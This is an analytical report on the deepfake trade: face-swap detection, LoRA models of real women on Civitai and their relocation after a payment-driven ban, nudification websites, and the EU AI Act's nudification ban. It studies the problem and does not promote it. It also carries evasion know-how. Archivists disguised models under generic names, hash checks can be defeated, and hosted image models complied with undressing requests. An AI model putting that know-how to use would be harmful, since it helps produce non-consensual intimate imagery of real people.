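In a 2023 experiment by Bray and colleagues, people identified synthetic faces only about 60% of the time, which Puri describes as marginally better than guessing. StyleGAN2, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, generated the faces. They depicted people who do not exist, so the result is an imperfect guide to how well people detect face swaps of a colleague they know. As in the voice experiments, participants also knew that some of the faces were fake.

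Face recognition is no better a defense, because developers train swappers against it. Shchekotov and colleagues found that results depend heavily on which recognition network scores them. The swapper REFace scored 0.64 for similarity to the intended person on the network used in its training, but only 0.39 and 0.41 on two others. This might suggest that a bank could protect itself with a network that no developer has trained against.

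Another of their tests makes this less promising. They used a network that had played no part in training ALADDIN to pick out the intended person in each of 1,000 swaps from among all the source faces. For one version of ALADDIN, the network ranked the right person first 96% of the time. A bank's check instead compares a face with one document and applies a cutoff, but a swap that such a network can match to the right person this reliably has a good chance of passing.

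Shchekotov and colleagues released ALADDIN with a detector for manipulated images, but it recognizes only ALADDIN's images, and they warn that it is not a general deepfake detector. A fraudster can choose a face swapper whose developers never made a detector.

Even a good general detector would flag many honest applicants. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 applicants to a bank use a swapped face, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 fraudsters and 999 honest applicants. The bank could reasonably ask flagged applicants for more evidence, but not reject them based on the flag alone.

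### Attempts to restrict the tools

Since 2024, GitHub has banned projects designed or promoted for making non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation with synthetic media. The rule depends on a project's purpose, so it does not cover a face swapper whose developers present it as a tool for film or research. Petrov and colleagues described DeepFaceLab as a tool for visual effects and for research on detecting fakes, and both uses are real. The code for FaceFusion, which Luo and colleagues cite as their reference for InSwapper, was on GitHub in September 2025.

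Keeping a model's training method secret is different from controlling its use. InsightFace has not disclosed how it trained InSwapper, so others cannot reproduce the model exactly, but the model is still widely used. Luo's group and Shchekotov's group both ran it for papers published in October 2026.

Luo and colleagues also used InSwapper to make training data. No real video shows one person with exactly another's expression, so a developer has no correct answer to train toward. The team instead had InSwapper put other people's faces into real videos, then trained the new model to swap the original faces back, using the real videos as the correct answers. A good enough swapper can therefore help train its successors, which would keep working even if InsightFace removed every copy of InSwapper.

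Shchekotov and colleagues chose a more cautious release. They published the detector first and made the code public, but planned to give the trained weights only to approved researchers, under terms that forbid impersonation, fraud and non-consensual content. One of them works for Sumsub, which sells identity checks and funded the work through a donation. The team argues that convincing swappers are already public and that detector builders need examples at least as convincing.

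The argument is reasonable, but public code weakens the restriction on the weights. The main training stage took 18 H100-hours, so someone could repeat it on one rented H100 in less than a day. They would still need to collect and filter about four million face images and get the training to work, which is enough to deter a casual user. A criminal group that wants a live swapper has little reason to do this when InSwapper is available and fast.

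### Checks at the point of use

The Hong Kong police advise people on a suspicious video call to ask the other person to turn their head and to test them with questions. Either test would have exposed the Arup meeting, because it was a recording and could not respond. A live swap is harder to catch this way because it follows the head of a real person, who can also answer questions. Older face swappers tend to show visible flaws when the head turns far to the side or a hand covers the face, so the advice is still somewhat useful, but it will become less so as the models improve.

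A liveness test automates the same idea. The app asks a customer to blink or turn their head, or analyzes the picture for signs that a real face is in front of the camera. This works well against someone who holds up a photo, but less well against a fraudster who feeds altered video into the app in place of the camera's picture.

Device attestation addresses that problem by using the phone's security hardware to show the bank that the phone and the app are unmodified, which gives the bank some reason to believe that the picture came from the camera. The check doesn't examine the face, so it works the same whether the face-swapping model took 10^16 or 10^26 FLOP to train. But an unmodified phone can still film a screen that shows a fake, so the bank also needs the liveness test. Attestation is also harder to apply to customers using a web browser on a computer, and it can shut out honest people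 with old or altered phones.

Neither test would necessarily have stopped the gang that changed the portraits on lost identity cards. If the new portrait showed a gang member, that person could pose for the selfie without a disguise, and the bank would find a live face, a genuine camera and a match with the altered card.

The Hong Kong government plans to add a chip check to remote account opening through its identity app, iAM Smart, with tests due to begin in 2026. The customer's phone would read the chip in their identity card and compare its data with immigration records in real time. Someone who alters a picture of the card cannot change those records. The app also runs a deepfake detector on selfies as one of several safeguards.

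For payments, the equivalent is to call the requester back on a known number. The Arup employee did check with the head office, but only after sending the money.

These measures protect only the transactions that use them. Registration for iAM Smart is voluntary, and about 4.5 million people had registered by May 2026. As long as banks accept the older selfie check from other customers, a fraudster with a stolen identity can try that instead.

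## Image models of real people and the hosting site Civitai

An image model adapted to one person, unlike a face swapper, can draw that person in any place, pose or clothing from a written description alone. Until May 2025, the main public source of such models was Civitai, a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Civitai then banned all models of real people, in the same week that it lost the ability to take card payments. The ban is a rare large-scale test of distribution control, which targets those who distribute or support a tool.

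### How LoRA adds a person to an image model

Most models of real people are LoRA adapters, which work only when a user loads them into a complete image generator such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX. The generator stores what it has learned in matrices, which are grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

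W' = W + BA

*Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) explains that if W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The number r, called the rank, is small and limits how complicated a change the adapter can make.

A matrix with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns holds about 9.4 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 98,304 (2 × 3,072 × 16), about 1% as many. An adapter for a generator with 300 such matrices would hold about 29 million numbers and fit in a file of roughly 60 megabytes.

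To train the adapter, the user collects pictures of the person. The software adds random noise to them, runs the generator to remove it, and slightly corrects A and B based on each error. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method for language models, reports that it can cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. It saves less computation, because every training step still runs through the whole generator. Leaving W unchanged removes about two of the six operations per parameter in the formula 6ND.

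A user can also load two adapters at once, one for a person and one for a sexual act:

W' = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The file for the person need not contain anything sexual, because users can combine it with a separate file for sexual content. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes people downloading both kinds of file from Civitai and combining them on their own or rented computers. Civitai had always banned the resulting images but had allowed both kinds of file.

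The training takes very little compute. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, report that 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes can be enough. High-end gaming cards have that much memory. If one completes between 10^13 and 10^14 useful operations per second, the total is:

900 seconds × (10^13 to 10^14) ≈ 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP

Estimating the compute from the model's size gives a similar answer. FLUX.1 has about 12 billion parameters and divides a 512 × 512 pixel image into about 1,000 positions. At four operations per parameter for each position, a thousand training steps with one image each take about 5 × 10^16 FLOP.

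The European Commission's one-third test for modifications sets a threshold, for a base model trained with 10^23 FLOP, of at least 300,000 times the compute used in 15 minutes of training. The 15-minute figure comes from a video tutorial, and many people will take longer, but even a full day at the faster rate would use less than 10^19 FLOP. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged as celebrities on Civitai. If each had taken 10^17 FLOP to train, together they would have used about a tenth of the Commission's threshold for a single modification.

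### Counting models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute gathered their data before the ban, covering uploads up to December 2024. They first used Civitai's API to list every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity." They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and 80% were also tagged as LoRAs.

A second count, by Wagner and Cetinic (2025) in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, gave almost the same result. They used a marker in Civitai's data that identifies models of real people and found 33,804 among 221,304 adapters, or about 15%.

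The models tagged "Celebrity" came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the accounts uploaded only one. The tag did not reliably indicate fame, since at least one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The Oxford team searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with "Stable Diffusion," "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They excluded models with fewer than 250 total downloads on Civitai or fewer than ten a month on Hugging Face. They then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 models and labeled by hand those meant to depict an identifiable person.

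| Site and model family | Models examined | Models of real people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Civitai, Flux | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Hugging Face, Flux | 1,286 | 186 | 14% |

Judging by the names, 96% of these models depicted women. By December 2024, only a few months after Flux's release, about 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai were of real people. The study's headline figure of almost 35,000 models combines the results of its two parts.

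Civitai users who could not find the model they wanted could post a "bounty," an offer of payment for content made to order. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 14 months of these bounties. They included 289 requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men.

The number of models made or used for sexual images is harder to estimate. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer intent from tags, names and descriptions. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy," but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw." Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so an uploader with that purpose had a reason not to state it. The tags could also overstate sexual use, since "sexy" may describe a red-carpet photo. In the hand-labeled sample, 257 models counted as both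 sexual and person-specific, mostly because the person was an adult performer, and a performer's profession is weak evidence of what a downloader intended.

The download figures have similar limits, since someone who downloads a model may make any number of pictures with it or none. The study probably missed many models of private people, because it filtered out rarely used models and few strangers would want these. It is therefore strong evidence that many models of women who had apparently not consented were publicly available, but much weaker evidence of how many abusive images people made with them.

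### How payment firms forced the ban

Civitai first tightened its rules on April 23, 2025, according to Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the new rules banned several kinds of sexual content and depictions of self-harm. Models of real people could stay, but Civitai made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money on them. The loss of income may not have mattered much to uploaders, since Hawkins and colleagues calculated that tips for all the celebrity models had totaled only about $1,500.

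The concessions did not satisfy the payment firm, which Civitai has not named. Around May 20, the site announced that the firm had cut it off. From May 23, users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for "Buzz," the site's currency for generating images (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including private individuals and family-friendly pictures. Fan art of Indiana Jones was also banned if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the removal had to be finished that week.

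The announcement also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier, and the EU's AI Act. These laws may have made payment firms more nervous, but the firms themselves set the tight deadline. Two months later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing tools for making such images.

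Other companies also put pressure on hosts. In July 2025 the rival site Tensor.Art, where many Civitai users had moved their models, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment firms (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). Later that month Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai announced that its own image generator would stop offering Stability's core models (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). Civitai eventually regained card payments for a separate safe-for-work version of the site.

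### What survived the ban

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The figure comes from Wagner and Cetinic, who had recorded the site's contents before the ban and could see what had disappeared. It is higher than the earlier counts of about 34,000 partly because uploaders kept adding models. They added almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024, and five more months at that rate would bring the total to about 46,000.

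Some users had started saving models when the payment firm's demands became public. By late May more than 100 people had joined a Discord server for this, but Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than they expected. One member said that "many thousands" could not be backed up. On a Telegram channel devoted to non-consensual pornography, Maiberg found users complaining that the models were already gone.

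By July, the archivists had put more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. They gave the copies generic names such as "Test model" so that people searching there for a celebrity would not find them, and built a separate site that matched each original name to its copy.

About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore resurfaced on one large host within two months. The true survival rate must be higher, because 404 Media did not count copies on other sites or on people's own computers. Archivists probably saved popular models first, so the tenth that resurfaced may account for much more than a tenth of the demand.

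*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides later evidence from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request sexual images of real people. It covers posts from January 27 to March 8, 2026. Of the models that users shared through one archive, 63% had been deleted from their original site but were still available for download. People were therefore still finding and using some deleted models nine months after the ban. The 63% figure is not an estimate of how many deleted models survived overall, because people have most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone.

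Wang and colleagues made the broadest survey, covering eight model-sharing sites up to May 2026. They searched for image models openly advertised for purposes that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict, including pornography, violence and copyright infringement. Of the 23,947 they found, about 12% remained accessible through an archive after the original site banned them. The archive publishes no content rules and mostly links to files stored elsewhere. Models began moving there in large numbers on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change.

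The survey put only 935 models in its category for real people and deepfakes, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had found 34,439. The difference doesn't show that supply fell by 97%, because the earlier study listed everything under one Civitai tag, while the later one searched for a fixed set of words and would miss an adapter named "Test model." The small number is better evidence that people had stopped advertising such models openly, which is a real obstacle for someone who wants a picture of a film star and doesn't know about the archives.

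*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) gives a much higher figure of more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched terms associated with abusive imagery. But the terms included ordinary words such as "realistic" and "girl," so the count is a poor measure of how many models depict real people. None of these studies measured how many abusive images people made before and after the ban, which is the outcome that matters most to the women depicted.

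### Hugging Face and the copies

Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Hawkins and colleagues quote a broader rule against content published without consent, which would also cover an ordinary portrait model. However, 404 Media found no explicit ban in the policy on models of real people. Enforcement seems to have depended on complaints, and the generic names uploaders used made complaints less likely.

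More than a week after 404 Media's story, the models were still on Hugging Face. Transformer found dozens with explicit file names, and one that produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. That model had been on the site for almost five months, so Hugging Face was hosting such models before Civitai's ban. Transformer sent the company a list of links, and on July 24 Hugging Face removed only some of the models. It did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most. A spokesperson said its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules.

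Hugging Face could have found many of the copies without waiting for complaints. Civitai identified each model by its SHA-256 hash, a string of characters computed from the file's contents, and the archivists used the same hashes to find copies. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so Hugging Face could have compared its files with a list of those Civitai had deleted. Uploaders could defeat the comparison by changing a single number in each file, but they would then have to keep a new index. Matching hashes would at least have found the copies that 404 Media located through the archivists' index.

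### Satire, private sharing and accountability

A complete ban also removes lawful work. Two of the models that reappeared on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media acknowledged that people might want them for mockery or criticism. Civitai has said it is developing ways to verify consent, which could allow some likeness models to return. Verification would help actors who license their faces, but it would do little for satirists, because they rarely have their target's permission.

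A host would struggle to apply an exception for satire because it sees the adapter file but not the pictures people later make with it. An adapter trained only on press photos of a politician can produce a cartoon or, combined with a second adapter, pornography. The host could allow models of a short list of heads of government and accept that some people will misuse them, or ban them all and lose the satire. Either choice is defensible, but a ban is easier to enforce.

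Private sharing is a stronger objection to relying on hosts, because anyone with 20 photos can train an adapter at home and send it to friends. The Oxford study could not count unpublished models. People without the skill can hire someone to make a model. Wang and colleagues found one group of 668 models across three sites that advertised a custom model-making service with 914 completed orders.

A public library of models saves its users the work of training their own. The average celebrity model on Civitai had more than 400 downloads, so one person's 15 minutes of training served hundreds of others. Once a model is removed, anyone else who wants it has to find a copy, train their own or give up. Removal helps famous women most, because a teenager who wanted to humiliate a classmate was already unlikely to find a ready-made model of her on Civitai.

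The role of payment firms also raises the question of who should decide what sites like Civitai can host. 404 Media called these firms "the ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily get online. The firm that cut off Civitai has not publicly explained its decision, and the demands that began with its pressure covered fictional fetish content as well as models of real women. Payment firms have also been inconsistent. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe refused to serve sex workers while processing payments for Civitai.

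These are good reasons to want a legislature or court to set the rules. Still, reporters had been documenting abuse on Civitai since 2023, and the site's own rules had done little about it, while payment firms got the models removed within about a month. But their influence depends on how much a host needs them, and the archivists could keep their copies on Hugging Face without selling anything.

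### Editors that need only one photo

Person-specific models may be becoming less necessary. General image editors can alter a photo from a written instruction without being trained on the person shown, and some video models can likewise animate a single photo. The files for these tools don't name a particular person, and rules against models of real people don't cover them.

The 4chan study suggests that the targets have changed along with the tools. Of the 24,105 sexual images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified, 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of the difference comes from the choice of site, since MrDeepFakes, an important source for the earlier work, allowed only images of celebrities. The software used to identify celebrities was also only 88% accurate in a test on 100 images. The adapters that users shared on the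 board still overwhelmingly depicted famous women, so many of the images of private people must have been made by other methods.

Hugging Face hosts many general image editors as Spaces, demonstrations that run in a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, tested the models behind the most prominent ones in June 2026. Each model received an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to remove clothing, and seven of the nine complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

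Bouchaud and Semenzin also had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on the output, and none checked what users submitted. They then set up their own editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualize the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognizable.

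The report treats 73% as a minimum because the Spaces were not advertised for sexual use, but the true share could be lower if people who got an error reworded the same request and were counted again. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, the small share of recognizable faces fits the pattern on 4chan, and a ban on celebrity adapters would do little to protect most of the people in these pictures.

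Because Spaces run on Hugging Face's own servers, the company could apply API-level safeguards to them. In a letter dated July 30, 2026, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked what review Hugging Face carried out before an image-editing Space became public. A week later, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported that the group had built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. Such a test would not cover image editors that people download, but everyone who sent a request to the researchers' Spaces had chosen the hosted version.

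## Nudification websites and the European Union's ban

Besides the free image editors on Hugging Face, dozens of commercial websites offer nudification as their main or only service. A user uploads a photo and often gets the first fake nude free. The body is invented, but viewers may not know that. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has prohibited these services, regardless of how little compute was used to train their models.

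### From DeepNude to hosted websites

The best-known predecessor of nudification websites is DeepNude, a program for home computers that appeared in June 2019. Samantha Cole of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found that it turned a photo of a woman into a fake nude in about 30 seconds. The free version covered the result with a large watermark, while a $50 version added only a small "FAKE" stamp that was easy to crop out. The anonymous developer told Cole that the program used pix2pix and was trained on more than 10,000 nude photos of women.

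Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had published pix2pix in 2017 as a general way to turn one kind of picture into another, such as a map into an aerial photograph. It learns from pairs of pictures, an input x and the desired result y. One network, the generator G, draws its own version of y from x. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the generator's drawings from real results. The generator learns by reducing this loss:

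L = L_GAN + λ × |y − G(x)|

The first term falls when the discriminator classifies a drawing as real, which encourages realistic detail. The second measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the drawing and the correct image, and λ sets its weight.

The Berkeley team trained one version on 400 pictures in under two hours on a single Titan X, a graphics card that can perform about 11 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, two hours comes to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. With 25 times as many pictures and the same number of passes, DeepNude would have taken about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Larger pictures would raise the total, but even ten times that figure would be less than one ten-thousandth of the Commission's indicator of 10^23 FLOP.

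The developer withdrew DeepNude a day after Cole's article, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. Copies had already spread, as with VibeVoice six years later, and some kept circulating after GitHub deleted versions of the code. In 2020 Sensity, a company that detects deepfakes, described a bot on the messaging app Telegram that apparently used DeepNude's software. By the end of July that year, users had publicly shared the bot's fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

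DeepNude's customers ran the program on their own computers, but the bot's users sent photos to someone else's server and got pictures back, as customers of today's websites do. A hosted service is easier to sell to people who have only a phone, and it lets the operator charge for every picture. It also needs a domain name, servers and a way to take payment, so it depends on other companies that can cut it off.

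### Traffic and revenue

Several groups have estimated how many people use these services, but they counted different sites in different ways.

| Period | Who counted | Services | Estimated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Graphika, a network-analysis company | 34 | 24 million unique visitors |
| January–June 2024 | San Francisco City Attorney | 16 | 200 million visits, or 33 million a month |
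| First half of 2025 | Indicator, a publication on digital deception | 85 | 18.5 million visitors a month |
| October 2026 | Indicator | 10 | More than 38 million visits |

Visits outnumber visitors because one person can return many times, so the table doesn't show a fall in 2025. The two counts of visits are easier to compare. Ten sites in October 2026 received more visits than 16 sites did in an average month of early 2024. The lists of sites differ, but the comparison gives no sign that the largest sites have lost customers.

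Revenue is less certain. In July 2025, WIRED reported Indicator's estimate that 18 of the 85 sites had together earned between $2.6 million and $18.4 million over six months. Indicator based the estimate on the sites' prices, the traffic they sent to payment pages and an assumed share of visitors who paid. News stories often quote $36 million a year, which is roughly double the top of that range, while doubling the bottom gives about $5 million. Either sum would easily pay for the computing, since adapting an open image model can take minutes on a gaming graphics card.

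### What the ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Members of the European Parliament had pushed for the ban, which gained public attention after users of Grok, the chatbot on X, made large numbers of sexual deepfakes in early 2026. The EU published the regulation in its Official Journal on July 24, leaving companies about four months to comply.

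The ban applies to AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, except in cases such as police work where national law permits the material.

A provider breaks the rule by offering a system in the EU that is intended to make the banned material. It also breaks the rule by offering a system there without adequate safeguards if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification. A company that sells a general photo editor can therefore break the law without mentioning nudity.

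The ban does not cover cartoons, pictures of people who don't exist, or edits that leave the nudity in an existing picture unchanged, such as brightening the background. Medical imaging and virtual clothes-fitting remain lawful if no intimate parts are exposed or the person has agreed. The ban still applies when the depicted person's surroundings are absurd, as long as their face, voice or body looks or sounds credible.

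The ban covers audio, so it may affect voice cloners. With a recording of a real person, anyone can use an open cloner to produce sexually explicit speech in that person's voice. If a regulator considered that outcome foreseeable and reproducible, the provider would need safeguards, even for a model as small as ZONOS3-Mini. Nobody has yet tested this reading, and the legislators were mainly concerned with images.

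None of these conditions involves training compute, the number of parameters or the provider's revenue. The ban would apply equally to a model like DeepNude, trained with around 10^18 FLOP, and one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

The rule for users is narrower, because a "deployer" breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material, so accidents don't count. It probably doesn't apply to private individuals, since the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, and the 2026 amendments did not change that definition. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish blog post, says that the rule does apply to them. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is therefore more likely to face criminal law than the AI Act. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize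 making such images and then sharing them publicly without consent, but they have until June 2027 to do so.

### Consent and adequate safeguards

Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit." It must also apply to the particular picture or recording, so posting a beach photo does not count as consent to a nude version of it.

The consent must also come from the person in the picture, who is usually not the customer. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, a system intended for intimate material needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box ticked by the uploader seems unlikely to meet that standard, since it has the same weakness as the tick-boxes Consumer Reports found on voice-cloning sites. A site for adult performers might meet it by checking a performer's identity and asking for a live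 confirmation.

For other systems, the recitals list possible safeguards. A developer can remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and generated images, detect abusive accounts, and respond to complaints. The law doesn't require every provider to use all of them.

This standard is arguably vague. It sets no maximum failure rate, and terms such as "reasonable," "adequate" and "significant technical modification" are open to interpretation. A small company can't easily tell whether a filter that blocks 95% of attempts is good enough. A regulator could treat loading a ready-made LoRA from Civitai into an image generator as either a significant modification or ordinary use, because it takes a few clicks but can completely change what the generator produces.

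The recitals address part of this criticism. They treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, taking account of foreseeable attempts to get around them. The state of the art gives providers a benchmark. If Google's and OpenAI's products routinely refuse a plain request to undress someone, a competitor whose product fulfils that request will struggle to call its own safeguards state of the art. But the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than sufficiently reducing its likelihood, and courts may have to decide how much stricter it is.

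A flexible standard is useful because a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date. The uncertainty matters much less for dedicated nudification sites than for general image editors. When a website advertises that it undresses people in uploaded photos, a regulator can rely on the site's intended purpose and does not have to measure how often its filters fail.

### How the rules treat open weights

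*Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban but argued that it should spare legitimate uses. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports AlgorithmWatch's warning that holding developers of open models liable for every misuse by strangers would harm open research and leave the market to the largest companies.

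Köver reports that under the new rules, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. This differs sharply from the Commission's one-third test for modified general-purpose models. Under the nudification ban, training a LoRA for 15 minutes could be enough to make someone responsible.

The original developer must still consider foreseeable misuse that needs no significant technical modification. If it learns that people are getting around a safeguard, it must take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it released the system, and the recitals specifically mention open-source releases. For a downloadable model, reasonable measures might mean fixing only the next version.

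Alexandersson points out that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to prohibited practices. But the ban refers to AI systems, and a file of weights is generally only one component of a system. Alexandersson therefore considers it unclear whether the ban covers someone who only shares weights, but thinks it probably covers someone who adapts an open model to undress people. The archivists who saved Civitai's models might not be covered. The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on December 2 and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, so companies and campaigners can still ask it to settle such questions.

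### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, but Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower one. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which the owner might regard as a business expense.

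An order to leave the market could hurt a nudification site more than a fine, because many operators are anonymous or based outside the EU, which makes fines hard to collect. EU product-safety law lets national authorities demand changes to a website that offers a dangerous product. If the operator ignores the demand, the authorities can ask internet companies to restrict access to the site.

Most cases will go to national authorities. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for a system when the same company, or group of companies, developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A small website that uses another company's open model meets neither condition. Victims and organizations can complain to the responsible authority or go directly to court.

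Member states vary in their readiness to enforce the ban. Germany has assigned enforcement to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which received more than 40 new posts for its duties under the AI Act. According to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026), Austria had not yet named an authority when the ban took effect. Ireland's AI Office was only five months old.

### The first-day audit

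On the morning of December 2, Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator and Benjamin Shultz of the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation checked the ten most visited nudification websites. Nine were still accessible in both Germany and Italy. The sites drew an estimated 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide traffic, according to Similarweb web traffic data reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

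The one site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This fits the idea that operators with ties to the EU have more to fear from the ban, but one site is very little evidence. NewsIreland.EU also reports that Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research. Their interest casts little doubt on the main finding, since anyone in the two countries could have checked whether the sites loaded.

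The researchers also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. None of the sites rejected it because of its content. Eight started to undress the woman without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mostly relied on pop-up warnings and boxes where users confirmed they had consent. The researchers found "no meaningful guardrails," according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's coverage.

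Using an invented woman solved an ethical problem but weakened the test as legal evidence. The ban protects identifiable people, so it doesn't cover a nude picture of someone who doesn't exist. A site could claim that it has a hidden way of blocking photos of real people while letting synthetic ones through. The test can't rule this out, although it is hard to believe of a business that advertises undressing people in uploaded photos.

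Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either to see how the sites process uploaded pictures or to have a legal way to test them with real photos that people have donated. If a volunteer donates a photo and signs a statement refusing consent to any nude version, and a site still makes one after someone ticks the consent box, an investigator has direct evidence that the box doesn't work. The investigator would need legal protection, because the test involves making the kind of picture the law prohibits.

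### Whether the trade still uses small models

At least two of the websites sent uploaded photos to a model they labeled Qwen, the name of a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The label doesn't identify the version, and the operators could have mislabeled the model. If the label is accurate, these sites use a much larger and more versatile model than DeepNude.

Qwen-Image, the family's best-known image generator, has 20 billion parameters. If each training image takes up about 1,000 positions, training compute, estimated as 6ND, reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 800 million images and 10^25 after about 80 billion. Alibaba says the training collection contains billions of images, so Qwen-Image has probably passed the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models but not the threshold for systemic risk.

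Nudification websites may no longer depend on small specialized models. Bouchaud and Semenzin's tests of general image editors suggest that an operator may not need to train a model. The website can consist of a general model, a hidden instruction and a payment page, in which case only the service built around the model is specialized.

The ban does little to make compute thresholds more effective. Alibaba may have the duties of a general-purpose provider, but those don't address nudity. Raising or lowering the systemic-risk threshold would not affect an operator who trained no model. The ban can apply directly to that operator, and it could require Alibaba to add safeguards if it offers an image-editing system in the EU.

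Two sites are too few to describe the whole trade. Other sites may use adapted versions of Stable Diffusion or models they trained themselves. The older, smaller methods still work, so a site that lost access to its current model could use those instead.

### The companies that keep the sites running

In 2025 Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 nudification sites it studied. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, was still serving some of them in December 2026. The closure of MrDeepFakes, the largest site for sexual deepfake videos, is the best evidence of what a provider can do. It shut down in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that it had lost data. A nudification site may be easier to move because it makes pictures on request and needs little more than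 its software and a new host, whereas MrDeepFakes depended on years of uploaded videos.

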